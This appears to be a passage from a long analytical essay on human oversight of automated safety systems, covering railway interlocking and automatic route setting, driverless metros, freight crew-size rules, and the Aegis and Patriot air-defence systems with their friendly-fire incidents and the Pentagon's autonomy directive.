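The transfer of responsibility also has a clear beginning and end. Once a pilot leaves a clearance to follow a resolution advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again on acknowledging the crew's report that they have returned to their clearance. If they are still returning to it, the controller can instead issue a different clearance and resumes responsibility once the crew acknowledge it. Under AERA 3, responsibility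 would have been in doubt throughout a shift.

Aviation divides control by time scale. Traffic managers balance demand and capacity hours ahead, controllers separate aircraft minutes ahead, and TCAS takes over in the last half minute if both have failed.

ICAO also protected the controllers' role. Under its rules, controllers must separate aircraft as if collision-avoidance equipment were not there, and the equipment must not affect whether an area needs air traffic services. An air traffic organisation therefore cannot use TCAS to justify employing fewer controllers or packing aircraft closer together. Zurich left one controller in charge at night for other reasons, and TCAS was then needed to compensate for the reduced staffing.

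## Railway signalling: machines that can refuse a route while the signaller directs traffic

TCAS acts only as a last resort, whereas railway interlocking checks every route a signaller chooses before the train may enter it. If the route is unsafe, the signal stays red. Fitts and colleagues cited interlocking as the precedent for having machines monitor people.

Interlocking is much older than any automation in the other four fields. English engineers built the first mechanical interlocking in 1843, and Parliament required it by law in 1889, after a disaster near Armagh in Ireland. In a mechanical signal box, steel bars jam one lever while another is in a conflicting position. Relays and then computers replaced the bars, but signallers continued to choose the routes.

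### Two trains and one set of points

Eriksson (2026) sets out the logic for a small piece of railway in *Why does it fail?*. In simplified form, a line divides at a set of points (a switch) into track 1 and track 2. Train A is arriving and should go onto track 1. Train B is standing on track 2 and should leave in the opposite direction, over the same points. Each train needs a route, a stretch of track from one signal to the next.

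The signaller requests a route for train A. Its signal may show green only if four conditions hold:

1. The interlocking has reserved the route.
2. All the points along it are in the right position.
3. No other train occupies any part of it.
4. No other reserved route overlaps it.

If the points are set for track 2, the interlocking moves them, locks them in place and then clears train A's signal. If the signaller then requests a route for train B, the fourth condition fails because both routes use the same points. B's signal stays red until A has passed and the interlocking has released A's route.

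If the signaller had asked for B's route first, A would have waited instead. The two orders are equally safe, so the interlocking allows either. The better order depends on factors such as which train is late and what is following it, and the signaller decides which to use.

Eriksson writes the rule for each signal as a logical formula. For train A it comes down to this:

green = A's route reserved AND B's route not reserved AND points set for track 1 AND points clear of trains AND track 1 clear of trains

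A signal can clear only if every condition is true, so engineers design the equipment so that a failure makes a condition false. A track circuit, for example, sends a small current through the rails to a relay. A train's wheels divert the current and the relay drops, which marks the track as occupied. A broken wire or a dead battery also drops the relay, so the signal stays at danger and the fault causes a delay instead of a collision.

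This protection works only if someone has written the formula correctly. When Eriksson deliberately left out the check on track 1, the verification software found a case in which the signal turned green with a train standing on that track. Engineers in Thailand used to check such rules by hand, which was slow and prone to error (Vanit-Anunchai, 2014, *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables*).

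The rules for Panthong, one of the Thai stations, also prevent a signaller from cancelling a route in the normal way once a train is close to its green signal, because the driver might not be able to stop if the signal suddenly turned red. An emergency cancellation takes effect only after four minutes. The interlocking also locks some points outside the route, so that another train that overruns a nearby red signal will not hit the train on the route.

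The interlocking does not guarantee that trains can keep moving. Vanit-Anunchai's computer model of Thai stations produced many situations in which no trains had collided but none could move because of the order in which the signaller had set the routes. The interlocking allowed all of these situations, and the signaller was responsible for avoiding them.

### Why a stopped train is usually safe

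An interlocking can refuse a request without proposing an alternative, because it can keep the signal red while the train waits on its own section of track, which no other train may enter. Aircraft have to keep flying, so a machine that blocked a controller's instruction would leave both aircraft on their existing paths, which might be more dangerous. TCAS therefore has to choose a manoeuvre.

This also weakens the case for automating signalling to make decisions faster. If a signaller takes five minutes over a difficult choice, the usual result is a five-minute delay. Railways still want fast decisions, since a late choice at a busy junction can disrupt trains for hours, but they can usually keep trains safe by stopping them, which air traffic control cannot do with aircraft in flight. A stopped train is still in danger if it is in a burning tunnel or if the signalling system has failed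 to detect it.

Trains do need a lot of room to stop. One travelling at 160 km/h (44.4 metres a second) and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs

44.4² ÷ (2 × 0.7) ≈ 1,400 metres

and just over a minute. A driver who misses a warning and first notices the red signal from 500 metres away will run past it. Interlocking cannot prevent this, because it controls signals and points, not brakes. Automatic train protection fills the gap. Equipment on the train receives the distance and speed for which the train has permission, calculates when it must start to brake, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Like interlocking, it has authority but little autonomy, in the terms of the National Research Council's 1997 panel.

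### Automatic route setting

In the late 1980s, British signalling centres began using automatic route setting (ARS), which requests routes based on the timetable without waiting for the signaller. When two trains need the same junction at once, ARS compares their delays and priorities to decide which goes first. Its requests pass through the same interlocking as the signaller's, so a bad choice can delay trains but should not make them collide.

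Signallers can override ARS by setting a route before it does, taking one train out of its control, or switching it off for part or all of the area. They can also place an electronic "reminder" on a signal, which stops ARS from setting a route there.

On older control panels, trains stopped if the signaller did nothing, but under Automatic Route Setting (ARS) they keep going. A signaller interviewed for *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010) called this "reverse thinking". ARS moves signallers from in the loop to on the loop, where they supervise the system and can veto its routes. The veto is limited because ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to guess what it will do and block it in time.

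Balfe interviewed eight working signallers and two experts, and analysed eight older video interviews. Most of those she interviewed liked ARS, with reservations, and only one preferred not to use it at all. They gave several reasons for overriding it or switching it off:

- Disruption. ARS does not know that a train has broken down or that a line is blocked. It may hold other trains back for one that cannot move.
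- Late running. It ranks trains by weights that engineers chose when they installed it, and changing them is expensive. A later national measure of punctuality played no part in its choices.
- Unpredictability. It recalculates every ten seconds, so a signaller who asks what it intends may get an answer that soon changes.
- Boredom. One signaller sometimes switched it off on quiet weekends to have something to do.

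The one signaller who praised ARS without reservation worked at a centre that had never had the money to program it for junctions. There it only followed the timetable, and he could predict what it would do. The signallers trusted ARS far less than the interlocking, which one told Balfe he trusted "100%".

Some of the signallers' workarounds created new risks. Reminders exist mainly to protect places where people are working on the track or a train has failed. Signallers also used them to stop ARS from setting routes, and one worried that his colleagues were getting used to removing them. Another preferred not to step in when ARS was about to make a "stupid move", because any delay would then be attributed to him.

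Managers had meanwhile given each signaller a larger area, in some cases the territory of five old signal boxes. One signaller doubted that a single person could run his area by hand at rush hour. OTA had worried about the same thing in air traffic control.

### How signallers spend their time

For *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), a researcher watched 21 experienced signallers at four centres during 24 ninety-minute sessions and noted every five seconds what they were doing. On average, they spent 48 percent of the time only monitoring, 9 percent intervening and 22 percent on things unrelated to signalling. They spent most of the rest planning and communicating. One signaller intervened for 1 percent of a session and another for 19 percent. Nobody left the workstation for as long as three minutes, and the signaller chose to work without automatic route setting (ARS)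 in only one session.

Signallers who intervened a lot were less likely to say they understood ARS or trusted it. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding matters more for trust in a real control room than laboratory studies suggest. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The analysis covered 19 people and compared their answers to 19 statements in three ways, making 57 comparisons. Nine were statistically significant, and about three would be expected to be so by chance. It is also unclear whether people intervene because they do not understand ARS, or whether those who often see it make poor choices come to feel they do not understand it.

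Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested how automation affected signallers' workload. Six signallers from a London centre ran the same half hour of simulated traffic three times: by hand, with fixed automatic routes that sent every train down a preset path unless the signaller intervened, and with Automatic Route Setting (ARS). Halfway through each run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station.

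| | By hand | Fixed automatic routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure (scale of 1 to 9) | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Score against the timetable, whole run | 75% | 82% | 85% |

Workload stayed lowest with ARS even after the closure, although it also rose most steeply with ARS. The difference in workload between ARS and the fixed routes was not statistically significant, which means the simpler fixed-route system provided much of the benefit. But the researchers chose a disruption that needed few telephone calls and no special safety procedures. Bad days on a real railway involve plenty of both, so the experiment does not refute the signallers who said that ARS made bad days harder.

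### From drivers to unattended trains

Automation has gone further in driving trains than in directing them. Engineers divide it into four grades:

| Grade | What the machine does | Staff on the train |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intervenes if the driver goes too far or too fast | A driver |
| 2 | Drives and stops the train between stations | A driver who starts the train, watches the track and takes over if needed |
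| 3 | Drives the train with nobody in the cab | An attendant who handles doors and emergencies |
| 4 | Does everything, including the doors | Nobody |

Paris opened Metro line 14 with unattended trains (grade 4) in 1998 and had converted line 1, the city's oldest, by the end of 2012. On both lines, the driver's job, in which seconds count, is automated, but people in a control room still make slower decisions, such as whether to hold trains or change the service.

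A metro of this kind is a closed system. One organisation runs similar trains on track that nobody else uses, often in tunnels, and doors along the platform edge can keep passengers off the rails. Main lines have level crossings, fallen trees, and freight and passenger trains from different companies. A driver can spot an obstacle that no sensor detects, and can deal with a breakdown many kilometres from the nearest station. Removing drivers also saves less money where trains are long and infrequent. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless ore trains over long distances in Western Australia, but on its own lines in remote country, so control of the surroundings seems to matter more than the train's length or weight.

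### Reversals in San Francisco and Washington

BART, the rapid transit system around San Francisco, opened in September 1972 with trains that drove themselves, each with an attendant in the cab. Three weeks later, a faulty crystal in one train's electronics turned a command to slow down for Fremont station into one to speed up. The train ran off the end of the track, injuring several people. Earlier that year, BART had dismissed three engineers who had warned that the control system was not ready.

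The track circuits also sometimes failed to detect a train. For a time, BART staff telephoned from station to station to check that the line ahead was empty before releasing a train. BART later gave that check to computers and kept both automatic driving and the person in the cab.

The Washington Metro also ran trains automatically from its opening in 1976. In June 2009, a Red Line train hit a stopped train near Fort Totten, killing nine people and injuring 80. Metro switched to manual driving soon afterwards. In 2010 the National Transportation Safety Board found a faulty track circuit, according to WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). The circuit had failed to detect the stopped train, a dangerous failure that its design was supposed to rule out. Progressive Railroading's *WMATA returns use of ATC on all Metrorail lines* (2025) reports that investigators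 did not blame automatic operation itself.

Manual driving was therefore an indirect remedy. Someone driving the train manually would have received the same false permission to proceed, but might have braked sooner. Manual driving made sense as an emergency measure, but it lasted more than 15 years.

Metro's managers wanted automatic driving back because they considered it safer and faster, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025). The return went in stages:

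- Red Line: the regional safety commission allowed it from 9 December 2024, according to WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025). Vantuono (2025), in *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*, dates the actual return to 15 December.
- Green and Yellow Lines: 23 May 2025.
- Blue, Orange and Silver Lines: 15 June 2025, which completed the system.

At first, the automatic trains overran stations more often. The GW Hatchet (2025), a student newspaper, reports about 220 overruns on the Red Line between December and April, compared with 144 on the whole system in 2023, when people drove the trains. A safety commission advised against extending automatic operation that April. Metro's general manager, Randy Clarke, replied that overruns were not a safety issue and that no automatic train had passed a red signal. The commission agreed to the next stage in May, and the Green and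 Yellow Lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days, compared with 40 on the Red Line.

An operator still rides in every Metro cab. The Washington Times (2025) reports that operators drive by hand in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when people are working on the line. Metro has returned to grade 2 automation, where it began, and has kept people to drive when a closed railway becomes less predictable.

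### Crew sizes on American freight trains

On American main lines, the argument is about how many crew members a train should have. New technology reduced the typical crew from about five in the 1960s to two by the end of the 1990s, according to METRO Magazine's *FRA Proposed Rule Looks to Enhance Train Safety, Codify Train Crew Size*. Railroads wanted to be free to run trains with one.

In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, dropped a proposed rule requiring two-person train crews. It said that railroads had a strong safety record without such a rule and that one could obstruct innovation, according to FreightWaves' *Federal Railroad Administration nixes proposed crew size mandate*. In 2024, under a different president, the agency reversed course and adopted *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, which sets a minimum of two crew members, with exceptions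 for one-person operations that pose no significant safety risk.

The railroads' trade association replied that no evidence connects crew size with safety, according to Trains' *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*. It also called the two-person crew rule an "overreach" into matters that employers and unions had always settled by bargaining. Greg Regan, head of the transport unions' federation, said that crew size was "fundamentally a safety issue", according to Trains' *Regulatory News Wire top stories of 2024, No. 9* (2024). Pete Buttigieg, then transportation secretary, appealed to common sense, since some freight trains are more than three miles long.

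Both sides have an obvious financial interest. The railroads are right to ask for evidence, but a lack of evidence that a second person helps does not show that one person is enough, especially if serious accidents are rare.

The rule has survived so far, but it isn't secure. In September 2025 Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri introduced a bill to repeal it, according to Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025). In April 2026 the FRA asked for public comments on First Coast Railroad's request to run trains with one person, according to PolicyRisk's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026), so railroads evidently still needed permission.

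A crew-size rule protects jobs more directly than human control, because it sets how many people ride on a train but not which decisions they must make. A railroad could automate nearly all of the driving and still comply by keeping two people in the cab.

### Missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

Since 2011, drivers on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales have read their speed limits from a screen in the cab instead of from lineside signals. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran without the temporary speed limits on their screens, though nobody was hurt. According to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h.

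The speed limit existed to give people time to cross. At a hypothetical crossing where people can see 200 metres along the track, they would have 24 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h, but only nine seconds' warning of one at 80 km/h.

A signalling computer had restarted automatically the evening before and had not loaded the restrictions. Network Rail's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* adds that a display wrongly showed them as loaded. Modern Railways reported that the signallers therefore had no sign of a fault. They learned of it from a driver, who told them that his screen did not reflect the long-standing restrictions.

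An interlocking is designed to fail safe, so a signal stays red if its track circuit loses power. The speed restrictions on the Cambrian line did not have this protection. When the computer lost its list of restrictions, it allowed trains to go faster, because a missing restriction looked the same as no restriction. The signallers' screen could not show the mistake, so only a driver who knew the correct limit could catch it.

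## Aegis and Patriot: rules for automatic firing set in advance by people

The Aegis combat system, which the US Navy first fielded in 1983, links a ship's radar to its missiles and other weapons. Unlike railway signallers, who cannot change the interlocking rules that engineers write, the ship's crew writes many of the firing rules months before a fight, and the captain decides when to switch them on. In 1984 the US Army fielded Patriot, a land-based air and missile defence system whose automatic rules came from its designers.

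Aegis and Patriot can both fire without a person approving each shot. According to CNAS (2015), at least 30 countries by then had defensive weapons with a supervised automatic mode for attacks too fast for a person to respond to.

### How long a ship has

A ship has very little time because the attacker may be aiming at the ship itself, and because the Earth's curve hides a low-flying missile until it is close. With heights in metres, a radar can see a missile at a distance in kilometres of roughly

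detection range ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A missile flying 4 metres above the water comes over the horizon of a radar mounted at 16 metres when it is about 24.7 km away (4.12 × (√16 + √4)). At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it would hit the ship 82 seconds later.

The crew has to act well before then. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they want to destroy the missile while it is still 5 km away, their interceptor averages 800 metres a second, and they need 15 seconds to confirm the radar contact and prepare the shot.

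| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection until the missile is 5 km away | 66 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Less confirming the contact and preparing the shot | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Left for a decision | 45 seconds | 7 seconds |

The second missile is little more than twice as fast, but it leaves less than a sixth as much time because the other delays do not shrink. The ship can have more time if an aircraft spots the missile from above, but it has less if the captain wants the chance of a second shot.

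Patriot crews face a similar problem with ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley considers these engagements too complex and too short for a person to control each step. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s.

The number of missiles matters as much as their speed. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told the defence analyst Paul Scharre that he thought manual control worked well against one or two threats (Scharre, 2018). But only ten or twelve people are on watch, and when several cruise missiles arrive from different directions, they may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and shooting at small boats.

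### How a crew writes doctrine statements

A doctrine statement is a rule for how Aegis responds to a track, the Navy's word for an object on the radar. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, says these statements set automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. The Navy does not publish the statements its ships use, but an invented one might make Aegis fire automatically on any track that is below 30 metres, is approaching faster than 250 metres a second and does not identify itself as friendly.

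Galluch described how a crew prepares:

1. Months before the ship sails, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors studies its likely missions, the region and the intelligence about threats there.
2. The board drafts doctrine statements, and the captain approves them.
3. The crew tests the statements together, because two rules that each work alone may overlap in unexpected ways.
4. When the ship arrives, the crew disables the weapons and switches the doctrine on, to check whether anything in the area would make the ship fire in peacetime.
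5. The captain then leaves the doctrine off until a fight seems likely. Switching it on takes seconds.

The crew sorts the statements into two groups. Non-saturation doctrine is for situations where people have time to evaluate each threat. Saturation doctrine is for an attack that would overwhelm them, and the captain can activate a whole package of it with one button.

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain delegates this authority in written orders to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the ship's combat information centre. When Galluch took command of a destroyer, he had 18 years' experience and had served on three Aegis ships.

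### Four settings and a key

Aegis has four settings for using weapons, according to Scharre:

| Setting | What the machine does | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Detects and follows tracks | Direct the engagement and order the shot |
| Semi-Auto | Also works out part of the firing solution, the data needed to aim | Decide whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action before the weapon fires |
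| Auto-Special | Selects and fires at any track that meets the conditions | Nothing, but a person can stop the engagement |

Despite its name, Auto SM still requires a person to approve firing. Only Auto-Special can fire without approval, while the crew supervises and can intervene. A captain can combine the settings, for example using Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning.

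The Navy's training text confirms that crews control Aegis through doctrine statements but does not list these settings, so the account of them comes mainly from what Navy trainers told and showed a visitor. The trainers did not let him record the exact commands.

A key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch also physically blocks firing. When the key is out or turned to red, no voltage can reach the weapons, whatever commands the software sends. The tactical action officer has to turn the key to green before anything can fire.

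Galluch's team demonstrated the settings on a simulator. In manual, the sailors identified a threat and launched a missile in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special took a few seconds. In the example above, the crew has 60 seconds between detection and launch against the slower missile and 22 against the faster one. Manual control would be quick enough for the first, but even Semi-Auto might be too slow for the second.

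Even in Auto-Special, the officer kept the key at red until Galluch ordered the shot, and turned it back to red as soon as the missile launched. In the last run, the crew let the computer fire and then destroyed the missile in flight. Scharre thought this showed that the sailors respected the automation but didn't trust it.

The demonstration is good evidence of how the Navy trains its crews, but it involved one simulated threat at a time. In a mass attack, the officer would have to leave the key at green, because turning it to red to prevent one mistaken shot would also stop the ship from defending itself against everything else. The crew would instead have to find the missile fired by mistake and abort it in the seconds before it hit.

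Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, expects crews to rely on automation more. Rich Calabrese, a director there, said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System* that Aegis could in theory always have run fully autonomously, and that crews choose how far to trust it. He saw "no time for the operator to be in the loop" because events move so fast, but then also used "in the loop" for operators who know what is happening and can cancel an action, a role known as being on the loop.

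### The USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire, and the computer did not select the airliner as a target.

The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian fast boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Sailors in the combat information centre came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. They sent warnings on military and civilian frequencies and got no reply. Rogers also knew the danger of hesitating, because a year earlier two missiles from an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors.

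The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data that the ship had recorded:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | The aircraft climbed steadily after take-off | It was descending towards the ship |
| Identification signal | A civilian code | A military code associated with F-14s |
| Path | A normal commercial route | An attack |

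According to Scharre, an F-14 took off at almost the same time as the airliner and turned away, and the crew confused the two tracks. The Navy's investigators instead thought the military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. An operator had pointed the identification equipment at the airport and had not moved it to follow the airliner.

The order to fire came about seven minutes after the aircraft took off and a little under four minutes after Rogers learned of it as a possible threat. A sea-skimming missile would have left far less time. The crew still had too much to follow, and once they expected an attack, they misread their screens. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

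Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, argues in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that better automation might have prevented the shootdown by helping the crew combine the data. Scharre agrees and adds that, under well-written doctrine, the system should not have fired on an aircraft that was following a commercial route and sending a civilian signal.

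Work's version is more convincing because it does not depend on how somebody wrote the rule. Aegis would also have fired under a rule that treated any fast aircraft from Bandar Abbas as hostile if it ignored warnings. The crew also had a reason to doubt a civilian code, since a military aircraft can transmit one. But Aegis displayed height as a number, and somebody had to compare successive readings to see that the aircraft was climbing. Software could have made that comparison and left the decision with the captain. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the case supports automating more of the analysis but is weaker evidence for automating the decision to fire.

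### Patriot's inherited automatic mode

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless the operator stops it. An engineer at the contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and the radar can more easily mistake one object for another.

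Army studies before 1984 suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and units were initially instructed not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley writes that the Army became overconfident afterwards, used less experienced crews and shortened their training. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he warned that this would lead to trouble. After the next war, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

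### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and so might have been heading for the battery. The rules allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defence. According to Scharre, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training made the decision. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft this way, but the Army had neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it.

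Commanders then ordered the launchers into standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which was supposed to allow a second look. That safeguard failed on 2 April:

1. Patriot units had lined up along the highway to Baghdad instead of spreading out as usual. Their radars probably interfered with one another, and one showed a ballistic missile that did not exist.
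2. The tactical director at the battalion wanted to prepare for a shot and ordered the launchers to ready.
3. The battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so two interceptors launched at once.
4. Near the expected position of the missile, the interceptors switched on their own seekers and found a US Navy F/A-18.
5. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw them coming, reported them by radio and tried to evade. They hit his aircraft and killed him.

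Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know that the battery was in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Physically, the standby setting did much the same job as the key on an Aegis ship. Turning the key to green also fires a missile if Auto-Special is on and a track meets the conditions. Galluch's sailors understood this and turned the key only when they meant to shoot, whereas the Patriot crew treated the same kind of action as a preparation.

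Sources disagree about blame. Scharre writes that nobody was found at fault in either incident. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot units, and Army researchers identified automation bias. In both cases the machine depended on a human order, but the people who gave the order accepted an incorrect classification.

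### Two ways to count the errors

Patriots also successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at coalition forces. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a "substantial success".

Scharre counts 12 engagements involving Patriots, three of them (25 percent) friendly fire. In one of those three, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, so that case is little evidence about Patriot's own decisions. Hawley counts two friendly-fire cases in 11 engagements, or 18 percent. Either rate is far too high for a system that people are supposed to trust with each shot.

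However, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same phase of the war, so Patriot shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with so many encounters, even a very unlikely failure could kill somebody. Prewar testing would have had to find faults that rare, including one that appeared only when the batteries stood in an unusual line.

### How commanders restricted automatic fire

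After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley says a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the coalition. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

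The restriction protected pilots but put troops on the ground at greater risk. That was defensible when many friendly aircraft were flying and Iraq had few missiles left, but it might not have been against an enemy with hundreds of missiles. Hawley himself thinks that highly automatic operation is clearly necessary against a mass attack, and that operators who trust the machine too little can also cause a defeat.

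Over the longer term, the Army also added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and it still reassigned people before they became experts. Similar errors occurred in later tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

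### Training, culture and other explanations

According to Scharre, the main difference between the two communities was that Aegis captains used automation to carry out their own intentions, while Patriot operators relied on rules that others had written years before. He presents the Aegis community as a high-reliability organisation, which runs a dangerous system with very few accidents because its members are well trained, expect failures and learn from near misses.

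Hawley, whom he interviewed, largely agreed. The Navy had spent heavily on training after the Vincennes incident, and its leaders were "absolutely paranoid" about a repeat. Sailors also used Aegis every day at sea and could see how well they were doing, while Patriot crews spent most of their deployments watching screens that showed little activity. The Army judged Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they had ready, which discouraged demanding exercises that some crews would fail.

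The equipment also differed. A Patriot crew could not have adopted the Navy's approach just by changing its attitude, because the automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues more generally that design largely determines the conditions for human oversight before a weapon reaches its users. The group therefore wants the Pentagon to certify such systems before it awards a contract. This argument fits the all-or-nothing mode well, but it does not explain why the Army used that mode against its own original instructions.

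The Navy's good record is also hard to interpret. When Scharre wrote, nearly 30 years had passed since the Vincennes without a similar accident. But Galluch described cruising in the Gulf for months with no doctrine active. Those months are some evidence of restraint, but almost none of how safely Auto-Special works when a captain turns it on. Patriot's two errors, by contrast, came in a few weeks of intense war, with many friendly aircraft in the sky.

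The Navy's careful culture did not prevent the Vincennes disaster, and much of that culture seems to have developed in response to it. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, examines the Vincennes and Patriot cases together with two later airliner shootdowns, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

Training and command culture probably explain why people used similar physical safeguards so differently, but they are a less convincing explanation for the whole difference in accident rates.

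### Combat in the Red Sea

From late 2023, Houthi forces in Yemen attacked ships in and around the Red Sea with drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. American Aegis ships faced repeated attacks for months, a test that peacetime operations could not provide. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS in early 2024 that a crew had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile.

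In January 2024 a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it. Phalanx is a last-resort gun with its own radar, and it can search and fire automatically once the crew enables it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers a mile in just over five seconds, so at that range nobody has time to consider an individual shot.

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. Both aviators ejected and survived. The crew had mistaken friendly jets for incoming missiles. Navy investigators criticised the captain's decision to fire and found that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the carrier group. The incident ended the long run without a serious Aegis error. As on the Vincennes, a person decided to fire. The incident supports the view that training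 matters but weakens the claim that the Navy had solved the problem.

Outsiders can learn much less from the campaign about automatic firing. Public accounts give the number of missiles and drones destroyed, but generally leave out which doctrine statements were active and whether a sailor approved each shot, so outsiders cannot tell from successful interceptions whether crews relied on Auto-Special.

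### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Scharre led the group that drafted it and later annotated the revised text (Scharre, 2023). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

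The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person in the loop, or even on it. It sets broad standards and a process by which senior officials approve or reject new kinds of autonomous weapon. Michael Horowitz (2025), who helped revise the directive in 2023, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and experts often cite such a requirement although none exists. Work reads the directive the same way.

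The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected, and as autonomous if it selects its own targets once a person has activated it. By this definition, Aegis in Auto-Special and Patriot in automatic mode are autonomous weapons supervised by a person.

Such defensive systems do not need the extra senior review if an operator supervises them, they attack objects rather than people, and they defend a staffed base or vessel against an attack that is too fast or too large for manual control. This exemption covers the cases where the argument for automating for the sake of speed is strongest. It also limits where the weapon can do harm, though an interceptor fired at an object can still kill a person, as in the F/A-18 case.

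The Pentagon has been more cautious about weapons that search for targets. Work cites LOCAAS, a small flying weapon designed to find missile launchers and attack any that matched its target library. After flying out 70 miles, it could search 62 square miles, or more if the targets were closer. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially on longer searches over larger areas. A radio link to an operator could have reduced the risk, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to attack. LOCAAS is a clear case of officials refusing a workable automatic weapon, although it had more time to act than a ship's defenses do.

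The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 version. Breaking Defense reported that the new text, at 24 pages rather than 15, added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. His order, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. An officer's ability to abort an Aegis missile in flight would meet that definition, but so might the ability to learn of a mistaken shot afterwards and prevent the next one.

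The deadline fell on 3 September, and by early December apparently no new text had appeared in public. While the update was pending, a defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military used autonomous capabilities. Horowitz had called that claim a myth a year earlier, and Auto-Special contradicts it.

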